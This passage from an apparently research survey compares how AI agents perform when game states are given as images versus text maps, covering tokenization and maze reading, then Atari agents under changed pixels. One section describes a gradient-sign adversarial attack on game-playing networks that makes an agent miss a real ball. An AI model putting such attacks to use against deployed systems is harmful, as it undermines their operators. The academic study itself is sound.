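Li and colleagues compare the descriptions at handoffs, where planner and actor look at the same observation and neither sees the other's description. Three of their rates matter here:

- The mismatch rate is the share of handoffs at which the two descriptions differ in at least one field.
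- State correctness is the share of those handoffs at which an agent's description matches the true state in every field. Planner and actor each have their own figure.
- Task success is the share of episodes that the game confirms as completed.

State correctness is a strict measure because one wrong field makes the whole description wrong. An agent that gets each of four fields right 86% of the time would score about 55% if its errors were independent.

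For the text condition, Li and colleagues replaced screenshots with a character map in Sokoban and a description of objects, doors and orientation in MiniGrid. Task instructions and budgets stayed the same. Each pair of agents played 350 levels eight times, with the models' extended thinking switched off. These are the results in percent when the same model filled both roles:

| Model | Mismatch: image | Mismatch: text | Planner correct: image | Planner correct: text | Success: image | Success: text |
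|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.5 | 9.6 | 88.2 | 98.4 | 86.3 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.6 | 2.5 | 53.7 | 98.7 | 71.8 | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 23.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3 | 48.4 | 28.4 | 71.9 | 12.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2 | 89.8 | 14.9 | 26.9 | 8.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.6 | 92.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

#### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

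GPT-5.6 Sol had the clearest problem reading the board from images. As planner, it described the board correctly only about half the time from an image, but almost always from text. Switching to text raised its success rate by much less, 13.9 points, because many of its errors with images evidently did not stop it from completing the level.

When the board was given as text, Sol's planner read it as accurately as Opus 5's, and Sol's actor read it more accurately than Opus 5's (98.5% against 91.7%). Sol still completed about ten percentage points fewer episodes, so poor choices explain its remaining failures better than misreading the board does.

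With images, Sol's planner and actor also made some of the same mistakes. They agreed in 58.4% of handoffs, but the actor was right in only 45.4%, so both gave the same wrong description in at least 13%. Agreement between two copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that either described the board correctly.

Other errors changed from one answer to the next. Li and colleagues showed each model 300 fixed observations and collected eight answers per role. Two of Sol's answers to the same image disagreed 35% of the time in the planner role and 42% in the actor role, compared with 6% and 10% for text. Much of Sol's reading of images therefore seems closer to guessing than to consistent misreading.

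According to a language-model judge, Sol's actor pursued the planner's sub-goal in 80.1% of cases with images but only 59.3% with text, even though more episodes succeeded with text. This may be because an actor that can read the board sometimes finds a better move than the planner's. An observer who didn't know the format had changed could have concluded that the actor had become less cooperative.

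#### The Qwen models and Kimi K3

Using text instead of images made no difference to Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate, and its descriptions of the board were wrong nearly every time in both formats. Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded more than twice as often with text, but its planner and actor disagreed even more than with images, and each described the board correctly in at most 27% of handoffs. When the 32B model planned and the 8B model acted, the success rate was 2.2% with images and 2.0% with text.

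Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model from the same company, improved from 12.9% to 63.6%. So some small or open-weight models can use text. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Qwen3.6-27B has fewer parameters than Qwen3-VL-32B.

Kimi K3's result is harder to explain because its success nearly doubled with text, although its descriptions hardly became more accurate. Text must have helped with something the descriptions don't cover. They leave out the positions of distant boxes, for instance, which an agent needs to plan a route. Text may also have made planning easier even where Kimi had read the image correctly.

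#### Keeping the image and adding the facts

Li and colleagues also tested adding a correct description while keeping the image. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as actor, this raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%, while replacing the image with text raised it to 78.8%. They describe the experiment with both image and description as Sokoban only, but its baseline figures are identical to those for both games combined, so the two improvements may not be comparable.

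This is better evidence for a reading problem than the format swap alone, because a few true facts produced most of the improvement while the picture and the rest of the task stayed the same.

Li and colleagues found similar evidence in a test of single moves. They gave an actor an impossible Sokoban sub-goal and checked whether it handed control back to the planner. Sol did so in 0.4% of cases. Adding relevant facts about the board, which Opus 5 had read from the same image, raised the rate to 94.5%. Extra text by itself did not help: the rate was 0.4% with irrelevant text of the same length and 0.1% with a description containing random values. An actor that keeps trying to carry out an impossible sub-goal may have failed to notice a wall, rather than being unwilling to hand back control.

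Two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B described the board wrongly in more than 40% of handoffs and completed only 22.8% of episodes, even with a correct text description of the board in their prompts. These errors therefore can't come from the picture alone.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge, Li and colleagues found mismatches in 85% of failed episodes, but the mismatches did not necessarily cause those failures. Sol's two roles disagreed in 41.6% of handoffs with images and still completed most episodes, so a failed episode could easily contain a harmless mismatch. The experiments with added facts are stronger evidence of causation.

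### The Lockbox, where exact information did not help

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, report a case where images seemed to work better than an exact description. Their agent controlled a robot arm in front of a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to discover these dependencies by trial and error. It wins by moving one particular part within 20 steps.

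OpenAI's o1 played ten trials with each of three inputs: a colour photograph, a photograph with depth information, and text that gave the exact position of every part. The instructions and the starting position were the same.

The agent's success rate peaked at 80% with all three inputs. It reached that rate after 11 steps with photographs and 15 with the exact text, while photographs with depth information mostly fell in between. A hand-written strategy modelled on human behavior reached 80% after 9 steps and eventually solved every trial.

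Zenkri and Brock conclude that the agent performed best with photographs and worst with exact information. With ten trials per input, a single trial changes a success rate by ten points, so this order could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that exact information gave no visible advantage, which is surprising given how often the agent misread the photographs.

The agent also described what it saw after each move, and Zenkri and Brock counted how often it got the result wrong. The average error rate was 21.7% with photographs, 26.8% with depth information and 4.9% with the exact text. With text, the agent made six errors across four of the ten trials, each time stating something that contradicted its input.

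#### Noise that broke repetitive loops

Zenkri and Brock suspected that misreading might sometimes help by accident. They tested this in a text-only simulated Lockbox, using the older model GPT-4o because it was cheaper. They varied the probability that the agent would be told the opposite of what its action had done, and ran 30 trials at each setting.

Without noise, the agent solved 23.3% of trials. Success was highest, at roughly 66%, when 40% of the outcomes were false, and it fell with more noise.

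When the noise-free agent tried to move a blocked part, nothing moved, so it received the same description again and often repeated the same sequence of actions. A false report made the situation look different and could prompt the agent to try something else. Repeated sequences became less common as noise increased up to 40%, and success was higher where they were rarer (a correlation of −0.69). This correlation doesn't prove that repetition caused the failures, but that explanation fits how the puzzle works.

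If a part is equally likely to move or stay put, a report that is false 40% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits of information, compared with one bit for a reliable report. The agent did much better with this noisy feedback than with perfect feedback, which suggests that it used the perfect feedback very poorly. Zenkri and Brock don't report how often random moves would solve the puzzle. If random moves did about as well as the agent at 40% noise, the agent's success at that noise level would not require reasoning.

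The simulation is limited evidence about the robot. It used a different model, and Zenkri and Brock present it as evidence for a possible mechanism, not as an explanation of the robot trials. Photographs might also reveal something about how the parts block one another, which a list of positions leaves out. They consider this explanation less likely than the effect of noise, but the experiments don't rule it out.

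In the exact-text condition, o1 rarely misstated the result of a move, but it took longer than with photographs and did not solve more trials. Since the agent wasn't using vision in this condition, poor perception cannot explain all of its failures.

### What a gap between text and image measures

Suppose an agent would earn a return of J* if it read every state correctly. Misreading then costs it C(image) = J* − J(image) with pictures and C(text) = J* − J(text) with text. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap that an experiment can measure:

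J(text) − J(image) = C(image) − C(text)

If the agent reads text almost perfectly, C(text) is close to zero and the gap is a fair estimate of how much visual misreading lowers performance. GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to this in Sokoban and MiniGrid, where its descriptions from text were right in more than 98% of handoffs. Its gap of 13.9 points is probably near the true effect of its visual errors in those games.

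If an agent also misreads text, the gap between its text and image scores understates the effect of its visual errors. Qwen3-VL-8B had a gap of zero but misdescribed nearly every board in both formats, so its result gives no useful upper limit on how much visual errors lowered its score. In the matchstick puzzle the gap was negative, most likely because the text was harder to read than the image.

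The formula also assumes that J* is the same for both formats. This is false if one format contains more information or makes planning easier, as text may have done for Kimi K3. The Lockbox simulation also shows that misreading can raise an agent's score. If false observations break an agent out of loops, it can score as well with images as with text even though it misreads a fifth of what it sees.

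An experimenter can check the most important of these conditions by having the agent describe the state in both formats, as Li and colleagues did. Without this check, the 7.7-percentage-point gap between glyphs and pixels in Craftax is hard to interpret. If Sol also misreads some glyphs, and those errors lower its score, then its pixel errors lower the score by more than 7.7 points.

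## Where the reading of a text map goes wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol rarely misdescribed a board that it received as text, but weaker models often did. Simpler tests can show where such errors come from, which a game score can't, because the model has to give only one fact about a map, such as where an X is, or a single route through a maze.

### How a grid becomes one line of tokens

As the Craftax example showed, a model has to work out a grid's columns from a sequence. Suppose that each cell is one token and that each row ends with a line break, which is also one token. Count rows r and columns c from zero. In a grid n cells wide, the cell at row r and column c is then token number

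p(r, c) = r(n + 1) + c

In a text map n cells wide, the cell to the right is the next token, and the cell below comes n + 1 tokens later, or 12 in Craftax's window. A model that knows the width can find any vertical neighbor by moving that many tokens forward or back, but the number is different for every width.

Many tokenizers join repeated characters, so the distance also varies within a single grid. The grid below is six cells wide, with an invented but realistic division into tokens on the right. Bars separate tokens, and ⏎ marks a line break.

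```
......        ...... | ⏎
..#...        .. | # | ... | ⏎
.@....        . | @ | .... | ⏎
......        ...... | ⏎
```

With one token per cell, the cells directly above and below the @ would both be seven tokens away. In this division, the cell above is five tokens back and the cell below is three tokens ahead. If the # were at the start of its row, the cell above would be three tokens back. Neither cell has its own token. One is the second dot in a two-dot token, and the other is the second dot in a six-dot token. To identify what is above the @, the model needs the number of characters in each token and has to add those numbers up.

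Real tokenizers are at least this irregular. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o's tokenizer can put up to about 32 dots into one token but often splits shorter runs in two.

A model can keep track of its column even when its tokens vary in length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model counts the characters in the line by adding up the lengths of its tokens, though certain character sequences throw the count off. Reading a map is more demanding because the model has to match columns across two rows, and an error of one character gives it the wrong cell. When it breaks a line, the same error matters only if the next word barely fits.

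### Finding one X among the dots

Bai and colleagues gave models a square grid of dots with a single X and asked which quarter of the grid contained it. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running Claude both with and without extended thinking. The grids ranged from 2 × 2 to 300 × 300, with ten trials for each model and size. GPT-4.1 was right 86% of the time on the five smallest sizes and 35% on the five largest, while guessing would give 25%. Claude fell from 98% to 61% without extended thinking and from 98% to 58% with it.

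Most errors came from the models misplacing the X. They usually named the correct quarter for where they believed the X was, except when it was close to a dividing line.

A harder task asked for the X's coordinates after a reflection across the middle of the grid, so an approximate position was no longer enough. On the five smallest grid sizes, GPT-4.1 was right 14% of the time and Claude without thinking 62%. Claude always correctly reflected the position it had read, so all its errors came from misreading the map. The OpenAI models sometimes also got the reflection wrong.

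These grids had a space after every dot, and OpenAI's tokenizer turned each dot and its space into one token. Removing the spaces improved accuracy considerably, though it should have made the task harder if uneven tokens were the main problem. Almost every cell was empty, so without the spaces, the row with the X became a few long tokens on either side of the X, which left much less to count.

Removing the spaces had the opposite effect when the models searched for a hidden word in a grid of letters. The tokenizer joined neighboring letters into chunks that often cut across the word, and accuracy dropped faster as the grids grew. Joining cells into one token seems to do harm only when those cells matter to the task, and a game map has many cells that matter and many that don't.

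On the smallest letter grids with three-letter words, GPT-4o found 15% of the letter positions and GPT-4.1 found 72.5%. Tokenization can't explain this difference, because both models use the same tokenizer and so received the same tokens.

### Mazes as grids and as lists of connections

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four models the same task in two text formats. The models had to write out the shortest path between opposite corners of a maze. An adjacency list names every pair of cells that connect. The other format, which the study calls a visual grid, consists of characters and not of an image:

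```
adjacency list:   (4,2) <--> (4,1) ; (3,4) <--> (2,4) ; ...

visual grid:      Row 0: ['.', 'S', '.', '#']
                  Row 1: ['#', '.', '.', '.']
```

These are the percentages of mazes solved, out of 50 per size, when the prompt told the models to reason step by step first:

| Model | 5 × 5: list | 5 × 5: grid | 7 × 7: list | 7 × 7: grid | 9 × 9: list | 9 × 9: grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
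| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 | 34 | 80 | 16 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 26 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 | 30 | 40 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

Joined runs of dots are an unlikely cause of the low grid scores, because quotation marks and commas separate the cells.

The instruction to reason raised Gemini's score on the 5 × 5 mazes from 8% to 86% when the maze was given as an adjacency list, but left it at 34% when the maze was given as a grid. An adjacency list suits step-by-step search because it already states which cells connect. The model can look up every connection from its current cell, write down the new cells and repeat. With a grid or Craftax's coordinate list, it first has to work out the connections itself.

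The gap between list and grid may be smaller than it looks, though. Some of the mazes had loops and more than one route, but Li, Zhu and colleagues counted a path as correct only if it was identical to their reference solution. This rule applied to both formats, but it may have lowered GPT-5 mini's score in particular, since that model answered almost every question about distances in 5 × 5 mazes correctly yet solved only 30% of those mazes.

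The two formats also can't show the same maze at the same size. An adjacency list can represent a wall between two neighboring open cells by leaving out their connection. A grid of dots and # signs needs extra rows and columns for such walls, so a 5 × 5 maze would take up a grid 9 or 11 characters wide. If the study enlarged its grids this way, the models had to search a larger map and convert their coordinates. The four models' grid scores are suspiciously close at each size, which would make sense if something other than reading ability, such as a mismatch in coordinates, limited them all.

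Van Noesel (2026), in *Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of multiple routes by using mazes with exactly one path between any two cells. The score was the share of the path that a model got right before its first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which doesn't, received the mazes in 11 formats, including images, ASCII drawings, grids in the data format JSON, tags for each cell, and adjacency lists. Scores across both models were highest with an adjacency list in JSON.

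Models also did much better when they answered with absolute coordinates than with turns such as "left", which forced them to keep track of which way they were facing. Models that used a formal search algorithm in their reasoning tended to get further through the maze. This fits the idea that adjacency lists help because they make search easy, although models may also be more likely to attempt a search on mazes they find easy.

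#### Questions about distance

After the maze tasks, Li, Zhu and colleagues asked models true-or-false questions about which of two places was closer. They presented the mazes for these questions only as adjacency lists, so the results show how well models reason about a maze when they don't have to work out its connections from a text map.

In the first set, each model answered four questions about a maze, and the last question repeated the first. On the first question, Gemini scored 94% at 5 × 5 and 70% at 9 × 9. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 32% and 60% depending on maze size, no better overall than guessing, although it had solved 78% of the 5 × 5 mazes. DeepSeek-Chat scored 50% at 5 × 5 on the first question and 84% when it was repeated.

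The study concludes that models fail to build up knowledge of a maze, partly on the evidence that Gemini and GPT-5 mini worked out the repeated question from scratch. Recalculating is slow, but it doesn't show that a model misunderstands the maze. Claude did refer back to its earlier analysis, but it only repeated its mistakes, and its accuracy on the first and last questions was identical at every size.

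The second set compared distances between the corners and the center. Gemini was right 79.1% of the time, DeepSeek-Chat 76.0%, Claude 66.5% and GPT-5 mini 51.5%. GPT-5 mini's average is misleading, because it scored almost 100% at 5 × 5 and 4% at 9 × 9. Guessing would score about 50%, so at 9 × 9 it probably didn't return usable answers. Its responses to different questions at that size were also nearly identical.

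### Coordinates in an empty room

In *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025), an agent had to reach a goal in a 5 × 5 grid without walls, moving one step at a time. Six formats gave the same information: two stated the coordinates of the agent and the goal, two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two described it in prose. Llama 3 models with 1 to 90 billion parameters played 100 trials in each format.

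Models reached the goal most often when they were given coordinates. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 66% of trials with coordinates in JSON and in 30% with the symbol grid, its best format without coordinates. The 90-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98% of trials with JSON, and the two largest models exceeded 74% in every format.

This task is close to the best case for coordinates, because the agent only has to read two positions and subtract one from the other to get the direction to walk. A grid offers no advantage here, since there are no obstacles whose layout the agent needs to see.

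Martorell also trained linear probes to reconstruct the positions of the agent and goal from the 8-billion-parameter model's activations. The probes recovered some of this information from every layer in every format. They worked best around layer 5 for coordinates and prose, and around layer 10 for text grids. The model may need the extra layers to turn a sequence of symbols into positions, though the probes don't show what those layers compute.

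So the layout was present in the network even in a format with which the agent usually failed. This doesn't show that the agent could use it to locate itself, because a probe can pick up traces of the text that the rest of the network never uses, such as how far into the prompt the agent's symbol appeared. Probes trained on one format also transferred poorly to the others, which suggests that they relied mostly on features specific to that format.

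In all six formats, the activity of 286 of the model's internal units predicted whether the next move would bring the agent closer to the goal. Silencing them lowered the success rate with JSON only slightly, from 59% to 55%. Silencing instead the units that tracked the agent's position in every format resulted in a 62% success rate. A feature that researchers can decode may therefore have little influence on what the agent does.

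### Errors during play

In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play arcade-style games drawn in ASCII. Some models confused up and down or matched up the wrong rows and columns, so they misjudged which cells touched. On sparse maps, they sometimes treated distant objects in the same row as adjacent. Tokenization might contribute to this last error, because a tokenizer can merge the dots for ten empty cells between two objects into a single token.

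Other errors had little to do with rows and columns. In some of the games, the avatar's symbol changes when it picks up a key. Gemini sometimes took the new symbol for a different object and responded as if the avatar had disappeared, even though the prompt explained the change. OpenAI's o3-mini handled the same information correctly. Agents also kept walking into a wall between them and a key. They may have overlooked the wall or failed to plan a way around it. As in Agentick, the prompt contained no history, so it didn't show them that the move had just failed.

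To make positions easier to read, Li, Lin and colleagues labelled each object with its row and column. GPT-4o-mini won 2 of 25 episodes of Aliens and 1 of 25 of Escape with these labels, and none of either game without them. It won no episodes of the other four games with or without the labels. Li, Lin and colleagues write that such labels improve understanding, but neither difference is statistically significant. Because the model loses nearly every game for several reasons at once, its win rate is also a poor test of whether fixing one of them helps.

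With the benchmark's standard prompts, o3-mini won 52% of its Sokoban episodes and 72% of its Zelda episodes, while GPT-4o-mini won none in either game. Evidently, a model trained to reason at length could read the text maps well enough to win.

Claude had similar trouble in an informal trial with two much larger games. A programmer connected it to a text version of the simulation game Dwarf Fortress, where it misjudged which menu item was selected and missed obvious rivers. These first errors came from missing information, because the terminal had dropped the colors that marked the selected item and the rivers. Restoring the colors fixed some of the menus but filled the map with color codes, which made it even harder to read. In the simpler dungeon game Angband, Claude walked in the wrong direction, bumped into walls and failed to catch a cat. Row numbers and a tool for looking up coordinates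 helped only as long as Claude checked its position after every move. The trial only illustrates the problem, since it had no scores, no second format for comparison and no model newer than Claude Opus 4.1.

### Drawing a map and being given one

Wong and colleagues, whose format comparison favored prose, also asked agents to draw their own maps. In a BabyAI task, the agent had to find an object and pick it up, using a text description of its surroundings. In one condition it had only the text. In another, it drew an ASCII map as part of its reasoning. In the last, a program added a correct ASCII map to the prompt. These are the mean scores over 25 runs:

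| Model | Text only | Draws its own map | Receives a correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

For Qwen2.5VL-7B, this amounts to 6, 17 and 4 successes. Wong and colleagues credit the act of drawing the map rather than the information in it, because drawing makes the model reason step by step about where things are.

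Qwen already had the information it needed, since it drew its map from the text it was given and the map can't have added anything new. Many of its failures with text alone were failures to carry out reasoning it could do when prompted.

The low score with the correct map is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have been unfamiliar with the supplied map's layout and symbols. If so, Qwen couldn't read the map properly, and the low score reflects a reading problem as well as a reasoning problem. They also did not test step-by-step reasoning without drawing, so the benefit of drawing a map might have come from the extra reasoning rather than the map.

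The result also depends on one model, since neither LLaVA model gained much from drawing. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B went from 0.10 to 1.00 on the same task when it drew maps, but it wasn't tested with correct maps. On a simpler BabyAI task, where the agent only had to walk to an object, drawing lowered Qwen2.5VL-7B's score from 0.96 to 0.60.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, found the reverse pattern. Their models read a description of up to eight objects and answered a question about the relative position of two of them. GPT-4.1 was right 85.8% of the time from the text alone, 83.8% when it drew a map first, and 92.8% when the prompt included a correct map. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all six models tested without extra training. GPT-4.1's own maps reproduced only about half of the relations in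 the description, so it must often have answered correctly in spite of its map.

The prompts are one likely reason for the conflict. Huang and colleagues included five worked examples by default, which would have shown the models how to read the maps. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 42.0% to 55.5% when given a correct map. It is a text-only relative of the model that did poorly with a correct map in BabyAI, which makes an unfamiliar map format a more convincing explanation of the BabyAI result. The tasks also differ. Answering one question about two objects takes less planning than fetching something over many moves.

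A simple way to settle this would be to give Qwen2.5VL-7B maps drawn by another copy of the same model, so that the format is familiar but the model does no drawing itself. If its score stayed low, the act of drawing would be what matters.

### Tokenization, training or reasoning

Bai and colleagues tested the role of tokenization by changing only the characters between cells, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. Giving every cell its own token, as Arghal and colleagues did in their study of goal-directedness, removes the problem of uneven distances. But it doesn't make the grid easy to read, because Claude and the OpenAI models also misplaced the X on grids of separated dots. Tokenization probably contributes to the failures described here, to a degree that depends on the map, but it can't be the main cause of most of them.

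Giving a model extra practice without changing its tokenizer can show whether training contributes to its errors. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of turning ASCII maps into descriptions. The share of correct statements in its descriptions rose from 55.8% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on questions about maps from 83.2% to 87.4%, so lack of practice was part of the problem. Training it to draw maps from text instead raised its accuracy on text-only questions from 75.0% to 82.2%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about supplied maps.

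Training on small maps may not carry over to larger ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained T5, an older and smaller language model, on 8,000 5 × 5 mazes. It solved 80.6% of new mazes of that size but only 9.3% of 9 × 9 mazes. Its accuracy would have dropped less if it had learned a general way to read a maze.

Weak multi-step reasoning is the hardest explanation to isolate, because most tests ask for a final answer that depends on both reading and reasoning. If reasoning were the only weakness, telling a model to think step by step should help with grids as well as with lists, but it did nothing for Gemini's grid scores. Extended thinking also didn't help Claude find the X on large grids. Both results suggest that the models have trouble reading grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have trouble with reasoning, because it answered distance questions poorly even when an adjacency list spelled out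 every connection. It did no better than guessing on the first set of questions and got only 66.5% right on the second.

A better test would score map reading and pathfinding separately. The model would first list which cells connect in a grid, then use its list to find a path. Errors in the list would be reading errors, and a bad path based on a correct list would be a reasoning error. Repeating the test with one token per cell would show how many reading errors come from tokenization, and repeating it after training on other grids would show how many come from lack of practice.

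None of the reading tests in this section included the strongest models of 2026, which seem to have fewer problems with small maps. As planners in the Sokoban and MiniGrid experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always described the board correctly from text but left out the positions of distant objects. GPT-6 Astra read a glyph grid thousands of times during its long Craftax episode without getting hopelessly lost. Neither result shows whether these models can trace a route through a large maze or match columns across a wide map, the tasks that older models failed most often.

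## Atari agents under changed pixels, and how far the likeness goes

Reinforcement learning researchers found a similar problem years before language models played games from text maps. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. When they drew one extra rectangle in the background, the agent's score fell from 302 to 3. GPT-5.6 Sol lost a similar share of its Craftax score when a coordinate list replaced the glyph grid. The comparison is limited because Atari agents learn and act very differently from language models, and many of the Atari experiments changed more than the picture.

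### From screen images to joystick moves

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network trained by trial and reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical design for Atari games. A program converts the last four frames to shades of gray, shrinks each to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks them, so the network receives 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. The program uses several frames because a single one would show where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

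The network's early layers detect small local patterns, and its later layers combine these into one number for each joystick action. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, each number is an estimate of the total reward after that action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In A3C and PPO, two other common training methods, the numbers are probabilities, and the agent samples its action from them.

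The network gets no instructions, legend or object names. It has to learn from reward alone which patterns matter, usually over millions of frames, all from the same renderer.

### Appearance, layout and rules

An appearance change replaces the renderer f with another, g, and leaves the game itself unchanged. A layout change moves things within the game, such as the walls of a maze or the player's starting point. A rule change alters what actions do or what earns points. Only an appearance change is a format swap. An agent that fails in a new maze may have read the maze correctly but not know the way through it.

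Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, made all three kinds of change by editing a game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, for example, a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, and writing zero into ten memory cells turns all the cars black. They trained PPO agents on the original games for 10 million frames and tested them on both the originals and the changed versions. For comparison, they averaged the scores of at least three people, who also practised only on the originals. These are some of the mean scores:

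| Game and change | Kind of change | Agent: original | Agent: changed | Agent trained on changed version | People: original | People: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars all one color | Appearance | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | Layout | 2312 | 456 | 2228 | 4592 | 6149 |
| Freeway, cars all at one speed | Rules | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
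| Pong, opponent often stands still | Rules | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | Rules | 1838 | 0 | 0 | 2344 | 12200 |

The labels follow the division above, but *HackAtari* groups the new maze with the changed opponent in Pong. In the first four rows, agents trained on the changed game did about as well on it as the original agents did on the original game, so these changes did not make the games much harder. The human scores are rougher. People did better when the cars were all one color. That shouldn't make the road easier to cross, so practice or chance probably explains some of the gain.

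### Changes of appearance

#### Noise chosen to do damage

Huang, Papernot and colleagues used the smallest changes, which they calculated to do as much harm as possible. To a stack of frames x they added the noise

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is low when the network strongly favors its current best action. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise J, and the formula shifts each pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction would raise it.

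They attacked agents they had trained with three algorithms on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. Noise with ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. Neighboring shades of gray in an 8-bit image differ by about four times that amount, so saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase the noise.

Another version of the attack concentrates the same total change in a few pixels. At ε = 0.001, this total is enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white. In a Pong example, this attack added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

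Like an ordinary change of format, the noise leaves the game's state and rules unchanged, but the attacker recalculates it for every frame using the weights of the target network or a similar one. The results therefore show how large Δ(f, g) can be when someone chooses g to harm this particular agent's performance. A renderer not designed as an attack might do much less harm.

#### Breakout with a new background

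Gamrian and Goldberg's changes were easier to see and had no such aim. They tried four backgrounds on an A3C agent:

- a fixed rectangle the size of a brick
- a square that moved between three places
- green lines
- diagonal lines on the left side

The agent scored 3, 0, 2 and 0. A person might briefly mistake the rectangle for a brick, and the green lines sometimes hid part of the ball, but neither would stop them from playing.

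They then tested whether the agent could still play if the picture looked familiar. They trained a second network on two unpaired collections of screenshots to translate frames from the changed game back into the style of the original. The agent, which was not retrained, acted on the translated frames and scored 362, 300, 300 and 338.

Gamrian and Goldberg used the game score to decide which version of the translator to keep, which favors their method a little. But no translator could have raised the score from 3 to about 300 unless the agent had kept its ability to play.

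Training the agents further on the changed game was a poor remedy, because they took at least as long to learn it as agents trained from scratch, and some took longer.

#### Colors and masks

In Freeway, giving all the cars one color lowered the PPO agent's score by about a fifth, a much smaller drop than the new backgrounds caused in Breakout. Some of this difference may come from the games themselves. A collision in Freeway only pushes the chicken back, so an agent that sees the cars badly can keep walking up and still cross now and then. In Breakout, an agent that doesn't find the ball soon loses the game.

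In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) removed most details of appearance from the game image before it reached the network. One of their inputs, a binary mask, has a white box wherever there is an object and is black everywhere else. Agents trained on these masks held up much better than pixel agents when the colors changed. This is partly built into the method, because a car of any color produces the same white box as long as the program that draws the boxes still finds it. The result still shows that pixel agents had come to depend on details of appearance they didn't need.

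### Changes of layout

Agents also do badly when the visual style stays the same but the game state changes. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the game Amidar so that they could edit its state directly. The player walks along a grid of tracks, avoids five enemies and earns a reward for visiting each track segment for the first time. When Witty and colleagues filled in one segment before the game began, the agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten, even though it started slightly closer to finishing the level.

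The researchers wanted states that the agent could not have seen in training but that a competent player would handle, so they also moved the starting point, removed or shifted enemies and added track segments. The agent did worst when they filled in up to four segments and when they moved the player. It mostly stood still, often until the game ended. Separate agents trained under these two conditions earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so both versions were playable.

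The original agent always started from the same place in a game without randomness, so it could score well by learning one route. Witty and colleagues found some support for this when they trained another agent that began each game with 50 random moves. It scored almost twice as high as the standard agent in the altered games.

The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man had a similar effect. The PPO agent still outscored a random player, 456 points to 135, but Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that it was following a remembered pattern and had not learned to navigate.

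In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained an A3C agent on standard Breakout, then tested it with the paddle raised by a few pixels or with a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent averaged 0.60 points with the raised paddle and 9.55 with the wall. Their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and plans with them, scored 41.42 and 35.22. They don't report the A3C agent's score on the standard game, so the size of its drop is unknown.

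Kansky and colleagues also trained an A3C agent with extra input channels marking the type of each object and the exact position of the paddle. It scored 11.10 with the raised paddle and 8.00 with the wall. The extra channels brought no gain with the wall, and the apparent gain with the paddle is uncertain because scores varied so much between episodes.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found that leaving things out of the observation made agents more dependent on the layout in Riverraid, a game in which the player flies a jet along a river. Agents trained with masks that hid the river still scored about 8,000, as much as the pixel agent, apparently because they had memorized the river's course. When the researchers changed the course, the pixel agent's score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, and the scores of the agents with masks fell to between 2,700 and 2,950.

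### Changes of rules

The best-known case comes from Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height, so the two are usually level. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) showed that trained agents exploit this by watching the opponent's paddle to decide where to put their own.

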